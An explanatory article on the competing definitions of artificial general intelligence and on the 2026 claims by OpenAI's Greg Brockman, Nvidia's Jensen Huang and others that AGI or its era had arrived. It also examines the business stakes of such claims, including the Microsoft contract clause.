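# Claims that the AGI era has begun, and how they are tested and disputed

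## What does AGI mean, and what does it mean to say that its era has begun?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI with roughly human or better ability across a wide range of tasks. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Within a week, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, noted that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. There is no agreed definition of AGI, and a system can meet one of the several definitions in use while falling far short of another.

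### How the term spread

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written in 1997 by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. He warned that this technology and molecular manufacturing could upset the military balance between great powers. Few people seem to have noticed the phrase.

The term surfaced again around 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book about attempts to build machines with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel writes that he did not love the name but preferred it to "strong AI", the phrase that the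 futurist Ray Kurzweil used. "Strong AI" implied that other AI was weak, which seemed unfair to a chess computer as good as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used the phrase for a thesis about whether machines have minds. The book came out in 2007, the year from which IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates the term's popularity.

The researchers who adopted the name "AGI" wanted to build machines with general intelligence, a goal most of their colleagues had stopped talking about. AI research at the time was largely narrow, producing programs that could play chess or help with medical diagnosis, but not both. The science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), traces the community back to the "AI winter" of the 1990s, a slump in the field when anyone who proposed to build a thinking machine risked ridicule. Goertzel helped to organise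 a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and an annual conference followed from 2008. He told Luke Muehlhauser, in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that the workshop showed him how many researchers had been pursuing such projects quietly, for fear of their reputations. He also kept the conferences neutral about method, because earlier discussions of human-level AI had tied the goal to one person's preferred approach or another's. That openness probably helped the field to grow, but it may also have left the goal vague, since a sharp definition would have suited some approaches better than others.

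Companies then adopted the term. OpenAI wrote AGI into its Charter, a statement of principles that heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. The Charter gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An undated OpenAI web page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, states the same mission but defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is a different test. *Our principles*, a new list of commitments that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026, keeps the mission but does not define AGI.

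### Four kinds of definition

The Charter definition is economic, in that a system qualifies by doing paid work better than people do. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026) divides it into two conditions, breadth and autonomy. The system must handle many different kinds of job, and it must do so without someone directing each step. Most of the definition's terms need to be clarified before anyone can apply it. "Most" might mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. "Humans" might mean the average worker or the specialist whom a firm would actually hire. The Charter also leaves open whether the work includes jobs such as plumbing and nursing. Fortune's launch report (2026) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as covering "all" economically valuable work, which is a much higher standard than the Charter's "most".

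ARC Prize, the organisation that makes the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, with about as little practice. The reasoning goes back to the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that a high test score shows skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the point. Someone who has memorised every past exam paper will do well in the exam, but an examiner can't infer much from the mark about how that person would cope with a new subject. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, holds a similar view. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn better.

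People who favour a learning-based definition do not agree on what counts as learning. The interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026) suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training ends. Brockman considered this an engineering detail. He said, in effect, that if the system adapts to its user, it does not matter whether the memory is stored in the model or in notes the model writes for itself.

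Another approach draws on psychology and considers human abilities one at a time. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed defining an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human cognition in intelligence testing. Google DeepMind has since published its own taxonomy of the cognitive abilities an AGI should match in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Under a strict reading of such definitions, one serious gap disqualifies a system, however well it performs elsewhere. Such gaps are common in current AI, and researchers call a system "jagged" when it is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that people find easy.

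Under the most permissive definition, a system is an AGI if it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, including tasks nobody specifically trained it for, regardless of how well it does them or how it compares with people. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University used roughly this standard when they argued in 2023 that AGI was already here.

### Breadth and level

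Musser contrasts calculators with early chatbots to show that generality and level of performance are separate dimensions, so a machine can change on one without changing on the other. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any mathematician, but it can do nothing outside arithmetic. An early chatbot was more general because it was built on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. It would attempt a sonnet, a recipe or legal advice, but it did most things worse than a competent adult.

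Researchers at Google DeepMind built a grading scheme on the distinction between performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces their definitions. Performance is the depth of a system's capabilities, measured against people on a given task, and generality is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) rates AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as very high on performance but narrow on generality.

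Performance and generality are harder to separate in measurement than in principle, because DeepMind's definition of generality includes a performance threshold. The early chatbot is very broad if the threshold is producing a relevant answer, but narrow if the threshold is doing as well as a professional. Breadth also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records an objection by the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the DeepMind scheme has only two levels of generality, narrow and general, where they would use five. Goertzel had conceded years earlier that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, though some are more general than others.

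In ordinary use, people conflate the dimensions. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at most or all intellectual tasks. One of the sample definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* does this by requiring an AI to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans, a test no person could pass. Goertzel and the other pioneers expected machines to surpass people eventually, but they saw the human level as an arbitrary point on the way and chose the word "general" to describe breadth.

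### One imagined system, four verdicts

Suppose a company trains a system called Porter on detailed recordings of almost every paid job. Porter, working on its own, outperforms current workers at work that accounts for 65% of all wages. But it learns nothing after training. If it is given a newly invented card game, it still breaks the rules after a thousand hands, while a twelve-year-old plays sensibly after five.

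Porter is AGI under the Charter definition, because it is autonomous and does most of the work, 65 portions out of a hundred. It is far from AGI under the learning-based definition, where the 65 portions don't count in its favor because its skill came from the recordings. It also fails the comparison with a well-educated adult, because it cannot form new lasting memories, which any adult can do. It easily meets a definition that requires only generality, and would have met it even when it was much worse at every job.

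People who disagree about Porter could all accept the same measurements, so more testing would not settle their disagreement. Deciding what the terms mean, however, might change a verdict. For example, if Porter's strengths lie in highly paid jobs and the economists count hours instead of wages, its share might drop from 65 portions to 40, and it would then fail the Charter definition as well.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a comparable exercise on real systems, testing the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up only under a definition based on task performance. Definitions based on learning, psychological profiles or a graded scale of capability did not support it, and the result under the economic definition was inconclusive because there was not enough evidence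 that AI was replacing labour. The variation among these verdicts is more useful than the individual verdicts, which are weak evidence about Astra because one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025.

Aguilera Briones infers that better AI may not end the argument, because the rival definitions measure different things. That seems right for systems like Porter, but less so for much more capable ones. A machine that learned any skill as fast as a person, had every human ability and did most paid work better than people would satisfy all four definitions. The choice of definition matters most while systems are strong in some respects and weak in others.

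### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

Porter's abilities are stipulated, but the evidence for what real systems can do comes largely from tests. Reports of those tests use a few technical terms. A model is the trained program itself, a very large set of numbers that its makers adjust until it turns inputs into useful outputs. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

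When a model is tested on a benchmark, software called a harness passes it the inputs, gives it tools and controls what it keeps in memory from one step to the next. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score. Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another, and Business Standard stresses that the model was the same in both runs.

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. Scores alone cannot show whether the ability the benchmark was meant to measure has also reached its limit.

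### Threshold claims, era claims and forecasts

A threshold claim is the claim that a particular system meets a stated definition of AGI. The evidence that would count against it depends on the definition. A critic could challenge the claim that Astra meets the Charter definition by pointing to work that firms try to hand over to it and have to take back. Payroll figures would be weaker evidence, at least early on, because firms are slow to adopt even tools that work. A learning-based claim would be weakened if people pick up a new kind of puzzle in minutes and the system does not. For a claim based on human abilities, one clear deficiency may be enough. Almost nothing would count against the claim that a modern chatbot is general in the permissive sense, which is a reason to doubt that most people want to use the word that way. If the speaker has named no definition, they can always respond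 to a failure by saying that AGI never required that ability.

Forecasts give a date or a probability for a system meeting a threshold that none has met yet. "A system will meet the Charter definition by 2030" is wrong if none has done so when 2031 begins. Before then, a slowdown in progress can make the forecast less likely to come true but cannot refute it. A forecast of a ten per cent chance is consistent with either outcome, so the fair way to judge it is by the forecaster's record over many such questions. Forecasts are also as ambiguous as the definitions they use. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which two similar-sounding descriptions had median dates 69 years apart: 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for full automation of labour.

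An era claim is the claim that a period has begun that people will later identify with the arrival of AGI. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes Brockman making one when he suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would place the creation of AGI at about this time. People can easily mistake an era claim for a threshold claim, and Brockman's remarks could be read either way. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he told reporters that Astra qualifies as AGI. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of claim. He calls Brockman's a historical claim and points out that the first smartphone could begin the smartphone era without having every feature of today's phones.

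If Bauschard is right, Astra's failures are not evidence against the era claim, because Astra can fall short of every demanding definition of AGI and still turn out to have come at the beginning of the era. The claim is hard to refute today mainly because the most direct evidence will be the judgements people make some years from now. Its loose wording makes it even harder to refute, since "about this time" allows for the model that mattered to be a different one, released a year later.

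Later evidence could still count against the claim. If progress stalled for a decade and then resumed through another method, people would probably date AGI from that later breakthrough. They might instead settle on an earlier date, as Agüera y Arcas already does. The term might also drop out of use, which is plausible given that Altman himself reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch.

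The smartphone comparison is also circular. People speak of a smartphone era because billions of smartphones followed the first one, which nobody could have observed in the first week. A claim that the AGI era has begun therefore includes a forecast, usually undated, that systems generally accepted as AGI will exist and that people will trace them back to the present. Brockman's own account gives some reason to doubt that general acceptance will come. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that it "hasn't played out like that at all".

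## Who has said that AGI has arrived, and in what words?

Brockman's welcome to the AGI era came three and a half years after researchers at Microsoft first suggested in print that an OpenAI model might be an early AGI. In between, executives, investors and at least one well-known economist made similar statements, and some of them backed away from their statements within days. The exact words matter because a phrase such as "I think" or "about this time" can change what would have to be true for the speaker to be right.

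### Statements before the Astra launch

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described their experiments with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They tested the model on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, and concluded that it could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. The qualification "yet still incomplete" leaves open whether GPT-4 already counted as AGI.

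The economist Tyler Cowen was less guarded about o3, a model that OpenAI previewed in December 2024 and released on April 16, 2025. "I think it is AGI, seriously," he wrote on his blog that day, adding that he knew AGI when he saw it. This is one of the clearest claims that AGI has arrived, because Cowen named a model and did not hedge. However, he based it on his own impression after asking the model questions.

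Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published the essay *2026: This is AGI* in January 2026. They defined AGI as the ability to figure things out, and argued that software agents able to work at a problem for a long time already had it. But their definition sets no level of difficulty, so it covers both a child finding a lost shoe and a chemist working out why a reaction keeps failing.

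Sam Altman has spoken about AGI more often than any of them, and his statements are the hardest to reconcile. In late 2024 he guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and would "matter much less", which Heath contrasted with OpenAI's earlier talk of AGI elevating humanity in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he had stopped finding the term useful, as Goldman (2025) noted in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. He told the broadcaster CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because rapid advances had made the concept harder to define, according to Newsio's repost of CNBC's report, *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is 'not a super useful term'* (2025). A month later he made another forecast, that AI would surpass human intelligence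 by 2030. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) contrasted this with the earlier dates rival executives had given in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*.

Altman's views up to that point are compatible, since someone can know how to build AGI, expect to finish it by 2030 and dislike the term. His next statements are harder to reconcile, because he began to speak of AGI as something that might already exist. In an interview on the Big Technology Podcast, which Windows Central covered, he suggested that AGI might have "whooshed by". In early 2026, he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he took most of it back, as TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* recounts. He said he had meant it "as a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still require "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". If that many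 breakthroughs remain, his remark to Forbes was wrong on its ordinary meaning.

Jensen Huang made his first widely reported claim that AGI had arrived in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, released on March 22, 2026. Jacobs (2026) describes the exchange in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*. Fridman proposed defining AGI as a system that could essentially do Huang's job, meaning start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. He asked whether that was five, ten or twenty years away. Huang replied, "I think it's now," and then, "I think we've achieved AGI."

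Huang took the question to require only that a company briefly reach a certain valuation, though Fridman had asked about growing and running one. "You said a billion," he told Fridman, "and you didn't say forever." He had in mind something like an app that an AI agent builds, that millions of people use for a couple of months, and that then dies away. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like his own at "zero percent". He named no company that an AI had built in this way, so even on his narrow reading the claim was about what he thought AI could do.

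In a later Fortune article, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) writes that Huang "defined the word himself" in March as the ability to create a $1 billion company. But the exchange that Jacobs quotes suggests the definition was Fridman's, since Huang's "You said a billion" makes sense only if the figure came from Fridman. Huang had therefore adopted someone else's test for the interview and may never have held it as his own, which matters for interpreting what he said in September.

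That spring, Brockman still described AGI as something to come. He told Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate about how far text models could go was over, because "it is going to go to AGI". According to reports from April, he also estimated that AGI was 70 to 80% achieved. TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, a Chinese article published three days after the Astra launch, attributes a similar estimate of 80% to OpenAI executives. It also reports that they forecast the company would have an AGI system for internal use by the end of 2026.

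A percentage of this kind can only be a measurement if the total is known, and nobody has established how much work AGI requires. If Brockman did think in April that a fifth or more of the work remained, his view in September that OpenAI had reached AGI could equally mean that progress had been fast or that he had come to expect less of an AGI.

### Altman and Brockman in the week of the launch

Altman and Brockman expressed different attitudes to the term "AGI" before the launch. Hindustan Times wrote that Altman had "reportedly" called AGI, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term" days earlier. Hermes (2026), in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, a post on a small blog, places the remark on a podcast and quotes him more loosely as "going to say it's like an irrelevant marketing term". Neither account is as reliable as a recording, but the sentiment is consistent with what he had told CNBC a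 year earlier.

At about the same time, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that the AI industry, himself included, had been too ambitious on timelines. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, Senra had asked him about a prediction by Tobi Lütke, the head of the online-shop company Shopify, that every business would be up for grabs in 2026. Altman's answer need not be a retreat from AGI, because he could doubt that prediction and still think the underlying models were as capable as people.

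Brockman had by then recorded his interview with Stratechery, which came out the day after the launch. He called AGI "almost this blurry thing", and near the end he said that "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now". He would not say which model had started that era: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". He thought that with one of the three, OpenAI was "going to cross most people's AGI threshold". That is a forecast about public opinion, and it allows for Astra to fall short. Earlier, while explaining why OpenAI was merging its consumer and business products, he said "We want to build one AGI", using the term as the name of the product the company is working towards.

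He went further at the press briefing on September 3. He conceded that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing", but invited reporters to imagine looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI had been created. "I think it's going to be about this time," he said, and he thought "it might be about this model". He also said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, a reference to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and that it was better understood as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes this reply from The New Stack's report of the briefing. *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, from the Swiss outlet Blick, credits the phrase to the Financial Times, whose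 reporter may well have heard the same answer. It adds that Brockman denied AGI was a sharply defined threshold that anyone could measure mathematically. Altman had used "spiritual" earlier in the year to withdraw a claim that OpenAI had built AGI, while Brockman's answer stopped short of making the claim official.

The plainest sentence from that day is "For me personally, I do think we're there". He said it at the press briefing, although some accounts place it in the Stratechery interview. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, drawing on The Verge, places it at the briefing, and *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, from the Israeli site ynet, reports it as his answer there when someone asked directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The Next Web, drawing on the Washington Post, reports that he told reporters a shorter version, "I think we're there". The sentence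 is also missing from the Stratechery transcript, but Stratechery edits its transcripts lightly, so its absence would prove little without the three reports. The confusion is understandable because the interview appeared a day later and contains a similar line about the AGI era.

The order of Brockman's remarks affects how strong they sound. He first told reporters he would "leave it up to the reader to decide" whether Astra qualified, then gave his own view. Axios reported both, writing that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge Astra for themselves. Its headline, though, attributed the welcome to OpenAI.

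### What OpenAI put in writing

OpenAI was more careful on its own website, where its launch post uses the letters "AGI" only in the name of the ARC-AGI benchmarks. OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means that the model does what its users and makers intend. "Most intelligent" ranks Astra against other models, so it could be true even if all of them were weak. Every demanding definition of AGI requires a comparison with people, which this phrase does not make.

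Two outsiders quoted in the post come closer to what Brockman said. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describes Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", referring only to ARC-AGI-3. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a well-known mathematics benchmark, says, "The story is: end of one era, start of another", which sounds much like a claim that a new era has begun. OpenAI put this quotation at the start of a passage on scientific discovery and mathematics without explaining which eras he meant. Burnham does not use the term AGI, but readers who had heard about the briefing could easily make the connection.

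Business Standard noted that OpenAI had not made Brockman's suggestion a formal claim in its launch materials. The post also lacks a score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of paid work across 44 occupations. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) called this an odd omission, given that OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* criticizes the omission more strongly but concedes that it does not disprove AGI. It adds that even a high score would not have been proof, because GDPval consists of short tasks and a job lasts for months.

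In its launch post, OpenAI described the model as very capable but gave no indication that anyone at the company believed it was AGI. The public learned of that claim from one executive's spoken remarks.

### Huang's post of September 6

Three days after the launch, Huang congratulated OpenAI on X with the words "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and the Nvidia hardware it was trained on. Roytburg reports that Huang first wrote that OpenAI had used 300,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, then deleted the post and put up another that gave the figure as 100,000. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he also promised 400,000 more of the chips.

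Huang's wording was stronger than in March, when he had qualified his claim with "I think". He also no longer mentioned the test of a $1 billion company, and he offered no other test. It's hard to see how Astra could have brought about AGI if Huang had already declared it achieved in the spring, unless he now meant something more demanding by the term, which he did not say.

In between, on an earnings call in August, he described AGI as a senseless milestone and said that it had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot (2026). That use of the term ignores the "general" in artificial general intelligence, since it would also let a chess program count as AGI for chess.

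TechSpot calls Huang's September post his second declaration of the year that AGI has arrived, while Fortune counts two before it. Fortune probably either counts less firm remarks as declarations or includes one from an earlier year.

Reports also changed what Huang said. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes him accurately in its headline, but opens by reporting that he declared the era of AGI has arrived. This turns a claim that a threshold has been crossed into a claim that an era has begun, which is much harder to refute. The Next Web made the opposite change to Brockman's words a few days earlier, when its headline reported him as saying that AGI had arrived. He had said that he thought "we're there", that it might be about this model, and that others could decide for themselves.

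OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a very different tone on the day of Huang's post, calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns in AI development, according to The Next Web. His call does not endorse Huang's claim, but it does not contradict it either, since a person can believe that AGI has arrived and be alarmed by it.

### The other laboratories

Leaders elsewhere have often chosen different words. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that the industry was in the foothills of the singularity. By the middle of the year, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had also used "singularity" to describe the state of the field. Business Standard, which collected these remarks, explains that the word traditionally refers to a period when machine intelligence improves technology so quickly that people struggle to predict what comes next.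 Unlike AGI, the term describes the pace of change rather than what a system can do, so many narrow research programs could in principle bring about a singularity without any one of them being general. Hassabis's "foothills" is also cautious, because it implies that the steep part of the climb has not begun.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has deliberately avoided the term AGI, which he called imprecise and burdened with hype in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wrote instead about "powerful AI", defined by a list of abilities that included being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote about superintelligence rather than AGI in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), saying it was "now in sight". Both statements are forecasts, and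 Amodei's is easier to check because he listed the abilities he meant.

### Which kind of claim was each?

The table leaves out remarks that only criticise the term. "Threshold" covers claims made with or without a stated definition.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Words | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Bubeck and colleagues, paper on GPT-4 | "early (yet still incomplete) version" | Threshold, qualified |
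| Late 2024 | Altman, interview | "sooner than most people in the world think" | Forecast |
| January 2025 | Altman, written post | OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI | Forecast, undated |
| April 2025 | Cowen, blog post on o3 | "I think it is AGI, seriously" | Threshold, no definition |
| September 2025 | Altman, press interview | AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030 | Forecast |
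| Late 2025 | Altman, Big Technology Podcast | AGI may have "whooshed by" | Threshold, tentative |
| January 2026 | Grady and Huang of Sequoia, essay | "This is AGI" | Threshold, own definition |
| Early 2026 | Altman, Forbes profile | "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it" | Threshold, withdrawn |
| March 22, 2026 | Jensen Huang, Fridman podcast | "I think we've achieved AGI" | Threshold, Fridman's definition |
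| Spring 2026 | Brockman, Big Technology interview | "it is going to go to AGI" | Forecast, undated |
| Before September 3, 2026 | Brockman, Stratechery interview | "we're into the AGI era now" | Era |
| September 3, 2026 | Brockman, press briefing | "For me personally, I do think we're there" | Threshold, no definition |
| September 3, 2026 | Brockman, press briefing | "it might be about this model" | Era |
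| September 3, 2026 | Brockman, close of the briefing | "Welcome to the AGI era" | Era |
| September 6, 2026 | Jensen Huang, post on X | "AGI has arrived" | Threshold, no definition |

Brockman appears under more than one heading because he made different claims on the same morning, so people who disagree about "what OpenAI claimed" can both be right. A critic who lists things Astra cannot do is disputing "we're there". If a defender replies that eras begin with imperfect products, that supports "Welcome to the AGI era" but doesn't defend "we're there".

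### How Brockman's wording works

Taken literally, "Not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" means only that a person who feels the era has begun is not being unreasonable. Someone who thinks Astra falls well short of AGI could agree, because a reasonable belief can be false. Blick commented that as long as AGI is a feeling, nobody can refute it.

By appealing to hindsight, Brockman left the judgment to later observers, but he also told his listeners what he expected that judgment to be. Siegler noticed that Altman was framing the moment in the same way, and thought both men were probably wrong because there may never be one moment when everything changed. Brockman himself had told Stratechery that the single agreed moment never came. The two positions are compatible, since historians do date gradual changes, though they usually disagree about the dates.

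Brockman's phrase "for me personally" introduces the one sentence that commits him to something, and it limits the commitment to him. That is fair when a company has no settled view, and he may have been answering a direct question candidly. But he is OpenAI's president, he was speaking at its launch event, and he attached no such limit to his closing words. His audience could still hear more than a personal opinion, just as most people at a drug launch would hear a clinical claim if the chief executive said "personally, I think this drug works."

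He also never said what "there" meant, so reporters supplied different definitions. The Next Web used OpenAI's phrase about systems that are generally smarter than humans. Hindustan Times and Blick used the Charter's definition, which refers to economically valuable work. Information Age, an Australian publication that reported experts' doubts about the claim, described AGI as a system as intelligent as humans, and ynet described it as handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at a human level or beyond. Readers therefore got different claims from the same sentence, since Blick's version would need evidence about most kinds of paid work and ynet's only about intellectual tasks.

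Brockman did not say which definition of AGI he meant, so someone else has to decide what his strongest statement means before it can be tested. He could have prevented this by adding a few words, such as "by the definition in our Charter".

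## What does a company gain or risk by saying it?

For nearly seven years, OpenAI had a contract under which Microsoft, its largest investor, would lose valuable rights if AGI arrived. They rewrote it in April 2026, a little over four months before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. By his account, AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract when he spoke. His words could still affect what investors would pay for OpenAI's shares and what regulators and customers would expect of the company.

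### The Microsoft clause

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2019), Brockman wrote that OpenAI would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. He described AGI as a system that could master a field as well as a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The contract, which became public years later as a court exhibit, set a lower bar. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that it used the economic definition in OpenAI's Charter.

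OpenAI said the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI. Such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", according to OpenAI wording that VentureBeat quoted in 2023. Microsoft could therefore lose access to OpenAI's best models if OpenAI's own board decided they were AGI.

The next step is known only from press reports. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, described an undisclosed agreement from 2023. According to a summary reproduced in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This condition has little to do with generality. A narrow program that excelled at trading shares could meet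 it, while a system as capable as any person might not if competition kept its price low. It is also unclear how the condition fitted with the board's authority. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI alone had been able to decide whether it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration it made that it had reached AGI. If the panel confirmed the declaration, OpenAI's revenue-share agreement with Microsoft would end. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so it no longer risked suddenly losing the technology. The Decoder noted that the companies had not published the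 panel's criteria or members.

Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they changed the terms that depended on both. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, and Brockman's answer in September supports that reading. The status of the research methods is unclear, because neither OpenAI's announcement nor Microsoft's identical text mentions them.

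*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%. NTV's Turkish article *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) cites American press reports that OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the share applied to all of that revenue, OpenAI would owe Microsoft about $2 billion for the quarter. OpenAI gave up the chance to end such payments early by declaring AGI, and in return it could sell its products through other cloud companies. The journalist Alex Heath concluded in Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* that access to more computing power was clearly worth more to OpenAI than whatever AGI meant.

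The clause was still in force when Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI and then withdrew the remark, calling it "spiritual". If he had stood by it, people could have asked why OpenAI was not calling in the panel. That may not be why he withdrew it, but Brockman did not face that risk in September, because the clause had ended. Its end removed a reward for formally declaring AGI and also made it safer to talk about AGI loosely.

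### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise should matter more as AGI gets closer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited this promise as one way it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Another was a cap on shareholders' returns, so that nobody would be tempted to risk a catastrophe for unlimited profit.

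OpenAI's Charter promise to help another project applies only while that project might build AGI first. If OpenAI has already built AGI, the promise lapses. But if AGI is only near, which Brockman's "maybe it's the next model" allows, a rival with comparable models, such as Anthropic, could meet the two-year condition. OpenAI would then have to decide whether Anthropic is the kind of project it promised to help, and the Charter gives no outsider a say in that decision.

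Neither safeguard is as strong as it was. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own ordinary stock that grows in value with the business. The principles that Altman published in April 2026 leave out the promise to stop competing, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer do so. That conclusion may be too strong, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, but he does not say what would trigger them or offer to stop competing.

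### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, sued the company in a California court in 2024. He alleged, among other things, that GPT-4 was already AGI and that Microsoft's licence therefore should not cover it. Siegler remarked at the time that a jury might have to define AGI. In this dispute, OpenAI's opponent made the claim that AGI had arrived, because it would have helped his case.

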